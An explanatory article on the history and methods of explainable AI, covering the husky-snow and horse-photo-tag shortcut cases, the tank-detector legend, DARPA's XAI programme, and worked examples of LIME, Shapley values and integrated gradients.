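# Explainable AI as a response to classifiers that learned the wrong cue: how the field arose and what it has achieved

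## What went wrong in the snow and photo-tag classifiers?

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. What it has learned can be hard to see, because a modern neural network labels a photograph through millions of numerical operations, hardly any of which has a meaning that a person could check.

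Two image models are often used to illustrate how a classifier can learn the wrong cue. One was meant to tell wolves from huskies but responded to snow, and the other was meant to recognise horses but responded to a tag in the corner of the photograph. Both gave mostly right answers in testing. They are less similar as evidence than people often assume, because researchers created the snow fault on purpose, while the tag had gone unnoticed in a public dataset for years.

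### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "wolf" and "husky". A feature is any property of the input that the model can use, such as the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. Developers train the classifier on examples labeled with the right answer, adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. They then measure its accuracy on a held-out test set, which is data from the same collection that they did not use for training.

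A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the collected data but has no lasting connection to the task. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a model can classify the birds fairly well from the background. Others come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. Unlike the water, the signature is also an annotation artefact, which is a mark or regularity left by the people who made, labelled or processed the data.

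Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the developer wants the model to classify. Someone sorting photographs by habitat would want the model to rely on the water rather than the bird.

Training alone does not rule out shortcuts, because it rewards agreement with the labels regardless of how the classifier reaches it. Steinmann and colleagues add that a shortcut may be simpler to learn than the intended rule, and that the intended features may vary more between pictures than the spurious ones. A snowy foreground is large and bright in every photograph, whereas the difference between a wolf's muzzle and a husky's is small and changes with the pose.

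### Why held-out accuracy misses a shortcut

Suppose a test set contains 100 wolves and 100 huskies, and that 95 of the wolves and 5 of the huskies are standing in snow. A program that labels every picture with snow "wolf" and every other picture "husky" gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. Suppose a second classifier recognises the animals themselves and gets 90% right whatever the background. The table gives both classifiers' scores as the backgrounds change.

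| Test pictures | Wolves in snow | Huskies in snow | Snow detector | Animal recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced backgrounds | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed backgrounds | 5 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 5% | 90% |

A developer who saw only the top row would choose the snow detector. If a share *p* of the wolves and a share *q* of the huskies stand in snow, the snow detector's accuracy on equal numbers of each is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2. When snow is equally common behind both animals, the accuracy is 50%. A larger held-out set from the same collection does not help, because it only estimates the same 95% more precisely. The developer needs an external test, which uses data from another source and works only if that source lacks the same correlation between wolves and snow.

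The reversal in the table also happens with real models. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a text classifier to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. It scored 94.0% on the held-out messages. A second version, trained without many features that would not carry over to other texts, scored 88.6%. The researchers then tested both versions on 819 web pages about each subject, gathered elsewhere. The first version fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing, while the cleaned version scored 69.0%. One cause was the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

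### The husky and wolf study

The snow classifier comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find out whether LIME, their explanation method, could help people detect a bad model. LIME hides patches of an image and estimates from the changes in the model's output how much each patch contributed. The test needed a model with a known fault, so they trained one on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did.

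The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise images. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

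The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked each student whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

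Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The original 12 had all made other guesses too, and the students were much more certain after seeing the explanations.

These changes are large, but the study's design leaves open how much of them the explanations caused. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the sample was small. The study also had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Both errors clearly suggested that the classifier relied on snow, so a student who missed the pattern at first might have found it on a second look. A student might also have taken the repeated question as a hint that something was wrong. The students did not judge a sound classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could partly reflect a general effect of seeing explanations.

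The fault was also unusually easy to recognise, because it involved a single large, visible and familiar cue, and 12 students had suspected it without any help. The study gives fair evidence that an explanation can confirm such a cue for people with some training. It cannot measure how often classifiers go wrong in this way, because the researchers chose the photographs to produce the fault.

### How the story changed in the retelling

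Later accounts have dropped much of this detail, and some of the omissions began close to the source. Singh's lecture slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show the words "Only 1 mistake!" before revealing that the model is a snow detector. A news item from the University of California, Irvine, where Singh taught, reports on one of his talks and describes a classifier that a student had made in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first". A speaker may reasonably save the surprise for the end, but the news item leaves readers thinking that the flaw was an accident.

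Researchers have repeated the story in similar form. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cite the wolves and huskies as another example of a model learning an artefact, but do not mention that the model's makers had planted the artefact.

Other versions of the story attribute the mistake to a neural network. PNNL (2021), a United States national laboratory, cites "the wolf and husky example" to explain why its scientists must check which aspects of the data a network uses. Wolfram's *Neural Network Sensitivity Map* describes a hypothetical neural network whose wolf pictures all contain snow. The original paper contributes to the confusion, because one sentence calls its model "the neural network". Inception, a neural network, supplied the features, but the rule linking snow to "wolf" came from a logistic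 regression fitted to 20 pictures. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a deep network learns from a large and varied collection of pictures.

Teaching materials sometimes swap the animals' backgrounds. In FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI*, every husky stands in snow and every wolf in the woods. Bridge's (2026) university lecture slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also pair huskies with snow, in a list of shortcuts under the warning that "some may be urban myths". The experiment was real, but the claim that its classifier learned to rely on snow by accident is a myth.

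Van Busschbach (2023) repeated the experiment in a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, this time training a logistic regression directly on the pixels of ten pictures of wolves in snow and ten of huskies without it. LIME again marked patches of snow when the model predicted "wolf". However, the model classified only 7 of 10 test pictures correctly, even though the test set had the same bias, so it detected snow less consistently than the original. The explanations also depended heavily on the settings for generating the altered images, and van Busschbach concluded that the method was too unstable to find subtler biases. The thesis had no human subjects, so it did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

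### The tag on the horse photographs

The horse case is much better evidence of a shortcut that nobody planted. It involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues first reported it in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), and Lapuschkin and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, later described it at greater length.

The earlier paper compared two image classifiers. One measured small patches all over the image, summarised how they differed from a set of typical patches in a Fisher vector, and passed that summary to a simple linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. The researchers scored both by average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not. The network scored 72.12% over all 20 classes, against 59.99% for the Fisher-vector classifier,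 and led by about 25 percentage points for sheep. For horses the scores were almost equal, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier. From the scores alone, a developer would have thought that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

Bach and colleagues checked this with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from a model's output and divides it among the pixels. They drew the results as heat maps. For one horse picture, the network's heat map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted almost only the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. An average over many horse pictures showed the same concentration in that corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark. Because the tags appeared in both the training and the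 test pictures, relying on them raised a classifier's test accuracy.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed almost unchanged. The classifier had not labelled a picture of a sports car on a green meadow as a horse, but it did so after the researchers pasted in the tag. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they show directly that the classifier's output depends on the tag, and would do so even if the heat-map method were unreliable. The heat maps were still useful for finding which corner to edit.

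The tag appeared on only one horse picture in five, so it cannot by itself account for an average precision of 80%. Many of the other horse photographs came from show-jumping events. In these, according to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the classifier relied on hurdles and obstacles and gave relatively little weight to the horse. It scored 70.88% on boats largely by detecting water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The correlation between boats and water exists in the world, as does the one between wolves and snow, but the horse tag got into the data only through the choice of photographs.

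The two models learned from different pictures, so the comparison does not show that deep networks avoid shortcuts. The Fisher-vector classifier learned only from the VOC 2007 training photographs. The network first trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection whose categories include "zebra" and "sorrel", a kind of horse, and the researchers then adjusted it on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The two models shared only their test pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit much of the network's better behaviour to its ImageNet training, and they found that it also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes.

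Their paper also introduced the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that gives right answers by means of a shortcut. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. Controlled experiments, which the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described in a 1911 book, showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues from the people who questioned him.

The comparison is older than the 2019 paper. In papers from 2014, Sturm used "horse" for any system that appears to solve a problem without actually solving it, and in *The "Horse" Inside* (2016) he applied the comparison to programs that identify musical styles. He also drew a lesson about testing from the original horse, Hans. Harder sums would not have exposed Hans, because each new questioner still supplied the cue. Exposing him required an experimenter to control what he could see.

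## How did explainable AI become a research field?

Explainable AI predates the snow and photo-tag classifiers that often appear in introductions to the field. Programs could already explain their own conclusions in the 1970s. Researchers later built the snow classifier to test one explanation method, and used another to discover that a classifier relied on a tag in horse photos. These failures gave the field memorable examples, but its rapid growth after about 2018 owed at least as much to the success of deep learning, a large American military programme and European data-protection law.

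### Expert systems that showed their rules

The earliest programs to explain themselves were expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify infections and choose drugs to treat them. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) counts the MYCIN paper among the first to introduce computer-generated explanations.

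MYCIN reached its conclusions by chaining together rules of the form "if these findings hold, then this organism is likely". When the program requested a test result, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply, or type "how" after a conclusion to see the rules that had led there. These explanations took little extra work to produce, because the program displayed the same rules it used to reach its answer.

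A user can see a program's rules and still not understand the reasons for them. One MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children because the drug stains developing teeth. The rule did not record this reason, so the program could show the rule but not justify it. Its descendant NEOMYCIN, designed for teaching, therefore stored the strategies for solving a medical problem separately from the medical facts, so that it could explain both. Moore and Swartout adopted the same separation in their Explainable Expert System project. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes a later system, REX, which had one component to solve the problem and another to explain how the solution followed from the data.

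Expert systems eventually declined, and so did work on explaining them. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give two reasons why the early efforts fell short. A summary of a program's inner workings often doesn't give users an explanation they can understand, and the programs were too brittle to handle the complexity of real problems. The first reason applies equally to later methods.

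The abbreviation "XAI" also predates the famous failures. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), van Lent and colleagues were the first to use it, in 2004. Their system explained the behaviour of computer-controlled soldiers in an army training game.

### Explaining models that learn

A neural network has no written rules to display, so in the 1990s researchers tried to derive rules from trained networks, which they called rule extraction. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan program, published in 1996, used a trained network to label many inputs, then built a decision tree that gave the same labels as often as possible. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can follow how it reaches an answer. But the tree only approximates the network, and a tree large enough to match it closely may be too large to read.

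Other researchers explained one prediction at a time instead of the whole model. Baehrens and colleagues (2010) calculated how a small change in each of an input's features would alter the model's output, and used this to explain predictions of whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made a similar calculation for every pixel of a photograph, and used the resulting map to locate the object that a deep network had recognised.

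None of these projects began with someone catching a model using the wrong cue. One such failure did affect a decision in the 1990s, when researchers chose not to use an accurate neural network on pneumonia patients because a more readable model trained on the same data had treated asthma as protective. The case became widely known only in 2015, when Caruana and colleagues retold it.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

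The worry about shortcuts is older still, and for decades people usually illustrated it with a story about tanks. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US army trained a neural network to pick out photographs of woods with tanks partly hidden behind the trees. The network did well on photographs kept back from training but failed completely on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the photographers had taken the tank pictures on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. The network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

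*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, concludes that it probably never happened. The versions contradict each other on almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine. In Marvin Minsky's version, the difference between the photos came from how two rolls of film had been developed, and in Blay Whitby's it came from the angle of the shadows in the morning and the afternoon. The date ranges from the early days of neural networks to the 1991 Gulf War. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. No version cites an original report. A separate search, *Detecting Tanks*, considered a well-known collection of military images as the source but ruled it out because the Dreyfus version was already in print.

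The story of the tank detector probably began with a question at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin said to the speaker that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked whether this was so.

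A real project fits the description. In 1964 Kanal and Randall published a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. A related 1962 report describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures, so the network would not have had the cue in the story.

The essay's conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence has gaps. Nobody has confirmed that Fredkin attended a talk about Kanal and Randall's system. The army kept the final reports secret, so the lack of a public record is weaker evidence against a failure than it would normally be. Still, no one has produced a first-hand account of the network failing.

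The story circulated for a long time without creating a research field. In 1998 Neil Fraser retold it to argue that a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is almost impossible to analyse, and Null and Lobur drew the same lesson in a 2003 textbook. Both texts presented this difficulty as a reason for caution about neural networks.

Some researchers who measured the underlying problem looked for remedies other than explanations. Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to recognise cars in one public image collection, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on another. They hoped the results would lead to better ways of collecting data and evaluating algorithms, both of which a developer can use without looking inside the model.

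The tank story motivated at least one explanation tool. Henderson and Rothe quoted it in 2017 when they introduced Picasso, a program that draws heat maps for image classifiers. By hiding parts of a tank photograph, they showed that an existing deep network relied on the tank's treads and very little on the sky. But by then explainable AI already had a name and government funding.

### DARPA's programme

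Much of that money came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. David Gunning presented the planned programme to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016, the same month in which Ribeiro and colleagues presented the husky study at a conference. DARPA must have planned the programme before then, though a draft of the husky paper had been public since February and could still have influenced the details. Gunning and Aha cite the paper's explanation method as a promising technique, rather than its snow classifier as an example of a failure.

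The programme's goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha give two examples. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large data collections, and must decide which to pursue and which are false alarms. An operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route must know how it makes decisions in order to use it well on later missions. For the programme's name, DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it wanted to draw on the psychology of how people explain things to one another.

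Finding wrong cues fits this goal, since a user who relies on a system needs to know when it will fail, but it was not the main purpose. Gunning's 2016 slides for bidders list the ability to correct a system's mistakes with the word "perhaps" in brackets, and their scheme for evaluating explanations marks identifying and correcting errors as "extra credit". The intended user was also someone who works with a finished system, whereas shortcuts are mainly a problem for the developer, who can change the training data. After the programme ended, the Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) still justified it by the need for autonomous systems to explain their decisions and actions to human users.

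DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve development teams, each with a budget of roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Each team was to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. DARPA chose eleven teams, which at those rates would have cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year in total. Five teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. Work began in May 2017, with 18 months set aside for first demonstrations and 30 for formal comparisons.

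Gunning and Aha describe three strategies for making models more explainable:

- *Deep explanation* changes a deep network so that it learns features people can understand, or adds a part that generates explanations.
- *Interpretable models* have a structure that a person can follow directly, such as a list of rules.
- *Model induction* treats any existing model as a black box, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers a simpler model that approximates it.

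Several teams continued older ideas. According to Gunning's programme update of November 2017, a team led by Texas A&M University used deep networks to make predictions and simpler models to explain them, much as rule extraction had done in the 1990s. A Rutgers team explained a label by selecting the training examples that best taught a person its meaning. To explain why it called a face angry, for instance, a computer would show similar angry faces and different faces that are not angry.

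The approach most relevant to the problem of wrong cues came from Charles River Analytics, a research company. Its method systematically added and removed concepts that a user could name, and measured how the model's output changed. This automates the kind of edit that confirmed a classifier was using a tag in the image to recognize horses, but someone still has to list the right concept to test.

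A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Its members included William Clancey, who had developed NEOMYCIN decades earlier. Under DARPA's original schedule, the team would summarize psychological theories within a year and produce a computational model of explanation within two. The model was supposed to predict how good an explanation would be and how well it would work.

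The model that Gunning and Aha describe in 2019 is more modest. An explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which in turn affects how well the user performs the task and how far they trust the system. The team proposed ways to measure each stage. This helps researchers design experiments, but they still have to run them. Gunning and Aha say that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that an explanation's effectiveness has to be judged by how it helps people.

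The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme for the government, prepared a framework for such experiments. People would perform a task using the new system with all, some or none of its explanations, and using the best existing system that gave no explanations. These conditions supply the kind of control group that the husky study lacked. The first formal evaluations took place in the autumn of 2018.

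The programme ran until 2021. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists publications by members of the psychology team. Many of those from the programme's last years and afterwards are about how to test systems that people and AI use together, and one, from 2023, is about the minimum rigour such tests need.

### Other reasons for the growth

DARPA was responding to the spread of deep neural networks. In 2012 one of these networks won the main annual competition in image recognition by a wide margin, and companies and researchers soon adopted similar networks for speech, translation and many other tasks. Gunning and Aha write that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. They illustrate this trade-off with a "notional" chart, which shows an impression rather than measurements. Whether or not the trade-off is real, the belief in it was a strong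 reason to fund research on explaining deep networks.

Meanwhile, courts and public agencies were using algorithms to make decisions about people. One of these was COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold the program disputed the analysis. Outsiders could not inspect the program because its workings were a trade secret.

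Such disputes increased the demand for explanations, but explanation methods could meet only part of it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review by DARPA's psychology team, discusses four problems identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be confidential. It may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use information in a way that seems rational but is unreasonable or discriminatory. Or people may understand how it works and still want to know how it is consistent with the law or morality. Mueller and colleagues suggest that explainable AI might help with complexity. A heat map does little to address confidentiality, and it cannot settle whether a decision was just.

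European law added to the pressure for explainable AI. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would give people a "right to explanation" for decisions that algorithms make about them. Legal scholars soon disputed whether the text contains such a right, but the possibility still interested companies and researchers.

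Accounts of the field differ on which of these causes mattered most. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* emphasises the European regulation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* relays the view of Adadi and Berrada, whose 2018 survey is among the most cited in the field, that the term became popular after DARPA publicised its programme. Press coverage provides weak evidence for that view. Gunning's November 2017 update reproduces 14 headlines from the preceding eight months, several of them about DARPA's work, but the programme selected these headlines itself, and others are from general articles about the "black box" of deep learning.

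The causes cannot be separated by their timing, because they all became pressing between 2012 and 2018. Each led people who had to use, approve or live with an AI system to demand explanations, whether or not anyone had found a shortcut in it. A loan applicant, for example, might want an explanation even from a model that works as its developers intended.

### Papers, conferences and separate communities

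*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and found few results until about 2018 and a steep rise since then.

| Year | Publications | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | – |
| 2023 | 1,274 | +36% |
| 2024 | 1,963 | +54% |

The totals depend heavily on the search terms. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports 8,097 publications for 2025 alone, based on a search of a different database, Scopus, for "machine learning" and "interpretable" together. That search also catches papers that use "interpretable" only in passing. Both figures combine research on new explanation methods with papers that apply a standard method to a dataset such as hospital records.

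A more detailed study by Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found the same pattern, with growth from 2019 and a sharp rise after 2020. Its sample is small. The search returned exactly 3,000 documents, which suggests a download limit, and the researchers kept 1,521. Three of the five most cited works in the sample are surveys of the field. The paper that contains the husky study comes fourth, with 4,905 citations. Most of those citations are probably for LIME, which other researchers can use on their own models, rather than for the husky study.

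Researchers first met mainly at workshops attached to larger conferences. Gunning and Aha list workshops at the major meetings on machine learning, artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. The field has had its own conference since 2023, when the first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence took place in Lisbon.

The variety of host conferences reflects a disagreement over what an explanation has to achieve. Computer scientists who develop the methods tend to ask whether an explanation matches the model's calculations. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, tend to ask whether it helps someone understand the system or make a better decision. An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. An exact list of a network's operations would be useless to a doctor, while a simple, convincing story might raise the doctor's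 confidence without accurately describing the model.

Computer scientists are by far the largest group of explainable AI researchers. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) sorted about 5,200 papers by field of study, and computer science was so dominant that a second chart left it out to make the other fields visible. Even studies that involve users appear mostly in technical publications. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers. Of these, 44 appeared in computer-science publications, 31 in interdisciplinary ones and only 7 in healthcare publications. All but two date from 2019 or later, so for most of the field's history hardly any research examined how medical users respond to explanations.

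DARPA tried to bring the two kinds of specialist together by requiring both on every development team. Its psychology team still found that many AI researchers described their user experiments in too little detail for others to judge them. Mueller and colleagues recommended that researchers follow the conventions of experimental psychology and fully describe their participants, instructions, tasks, measurements and control conditions.

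Another community has formed around mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal features and circuits that produce it. *Unboxing the Black Box* found only 23 publications under that name in Web of Science for 2024, but the database misses much of the work that these researchers post online without publishing it in a journal.

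## How do methods that score parts of an input work?

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used in the husky study, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which exposed the horse tag, are feature attribution methods. These methods score each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Parts that raised the output get positive scores, and parts that lowered it get negative scores. Developers compute the scores after training, without changing the model.

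To score the snow in a photograph, a method has to construct a version of the photograph without the snow and compare the two. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choices this can involve: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a network. They conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions.

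Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a wolf in snow a "wolf" score of 0.90. The score is 0.70 with only the snow visible, 0.20 with only the animal visible and 0.10 with both hidden. Compared with hiding both, showing the snow alone adds 0.60, showing the animal alone adds 0.10, and showing both adds 0.80. The last increase is 0.10 more than the other two combined. The four scores don't determine how to divide this extra 0.10 between the snow and the animal, so each method divides it by its own rule.

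### LIME

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. "Local" means that it describes the model's behaviour near one input, not everywhere. For a photograph, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
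2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a short linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible.

The linear model *g* starts from a constant and adds one number for each visible patch. LIME chooses these numbers to minimise the weighted squared loss:

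Loss = Σ *π*(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ records which patches are on or off in it, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output and *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They limit the explanation to the *K* most useful patches, which they select with a regression technique called the Lasso, and then set the patches' scores with an ordinary least-squares fit.

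For the wolf photograph, suppose the weight halves with each hidden part. The table shows the classifier's scores and the fitted linear model's predictions of them.

| Visible parts | Weight | Classifier's score | LIME's fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.889 |
| Snow only | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.722 |
| Animal only | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.056 |

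The fit gives the snow a score of about 0.67 and the animal about 0.17, plus a constant of 0.056. It cannot match all four outputs, because a sum of separate contributions has no term for the joint effect of snow and animal.

The snow's score is a weighted average of two comparisons. Revealing the snow raises the classifier's output by 0.70 if the animal is visible and by 0.60 if it is hidden. The first comparison counts double because copies with the animal visible have twice the weight, so the snow's score is (2 × 0.70 + 0.60)/3 ≈ 0.67. The same calculation gives the animal a score of (2 × 0.20 + 0.10)/3 ≈ 0.17.

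A real photograph has dozens of patches and far too many combinations to try, so LIME tries only a sample of the combinations. In 2016, explaining one prediction by the Inception network still took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes. They note that users can measure how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. A poor fit suggests that the classifier does not behave linearly even near this input, so LIME's scores may be misleading.

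### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, it treats the parts of the input as the members and the output as the winnings. Each part's score is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time.

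The snow and the animal in the wolf photograph can be added in only two orders. If the snow comes first, it adds 0.60 and the animal then adds 0.20. If the animal comes first, it adds 0.10 and the snow then adds 0.70. The averages are 0.65 for the snow and 0.15 for the animal, which sum to the full rise of 0.80.

For an input with *M* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

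The sum covers every set *S* of parts that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the parts in *S* are visible. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on this formula. They showed that, once someone has decided what hiding a part means, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

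- *Local accuracy*: the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a part that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score does not fall.

LIME's scores for the wolf photograph lack local accuracy because, together with the constant, they add up to 0.889 instead of 0.90. LIME and Shapley values fit the same kind of additive model but weight the samples differently. LIME gives more weight to pictures close to the original, so each part gets two-thirds of the joint effect of 0.10. Shapley values give equal weight to each order of adding the parts, so each part gets half. LIME's two shares therefore add up to more than the joint effect, and its constant falls from 0.10 to 0.056 to compensate.

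Lundberg and Lee found weights that make a LIME-style regression produce Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. It gives infinite weight to the picture with everything visible and the picture with everything hidden, so the fitted model must match the classifier's outputs for them, 0.90 and 0.10, exactly. The least-squares fit then spreads the error equally over the other two pictures and gives the two parts scores of 0.65 and 0.15.

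The number of possible sets doubles with every added part, so a picture with 50 patches has more than a quadrillion sets. Kernel SHAP therefore uses only a sample of them. Faster versions use the structure of a particular type of model. For a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

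### Plain and integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model many times, whereas gradient methods use the same calculus as neural network training. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made their 2013 pixel maps this way.

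For the wolf photograph, let *s* and *a* be the visibility of the snow and the animal, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). A simple formula that matches all four scores is *F* = 0.10 + 0.60*s* + 0.10*a* + 0.10*sa*. When both are fully visible, the gradient is 0.70 for the snow and 0.20 for the animal. These add up to 0.90, which is more than the score's rise of 0.80, because each includes the full joint effect of 0.10.

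Gradients have a more serious problem where the score is flat. Suppose a wolf score rises as snow fills the picture but reaches its maximum when half the ground is white. In a photograph with deep snow everywhere, a little more or less snow doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the snow produced the whole score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. For an input of 2, the plain gradient gives the only variable a score of zero.

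Their alternative, integrated gradients, fades the input in from a baseline, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) · ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] d*t*

The input is *x*, the baseline is *x*′, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

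As the snow and the animal fade in together in the wolf photograph, the snow's gradient rises steadily from 0.60 to 0.70 and the animal's from 0.10 to 0.20. The averages, 0.65 and 0.15, match the Shapley values. The two methods can also disagree. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

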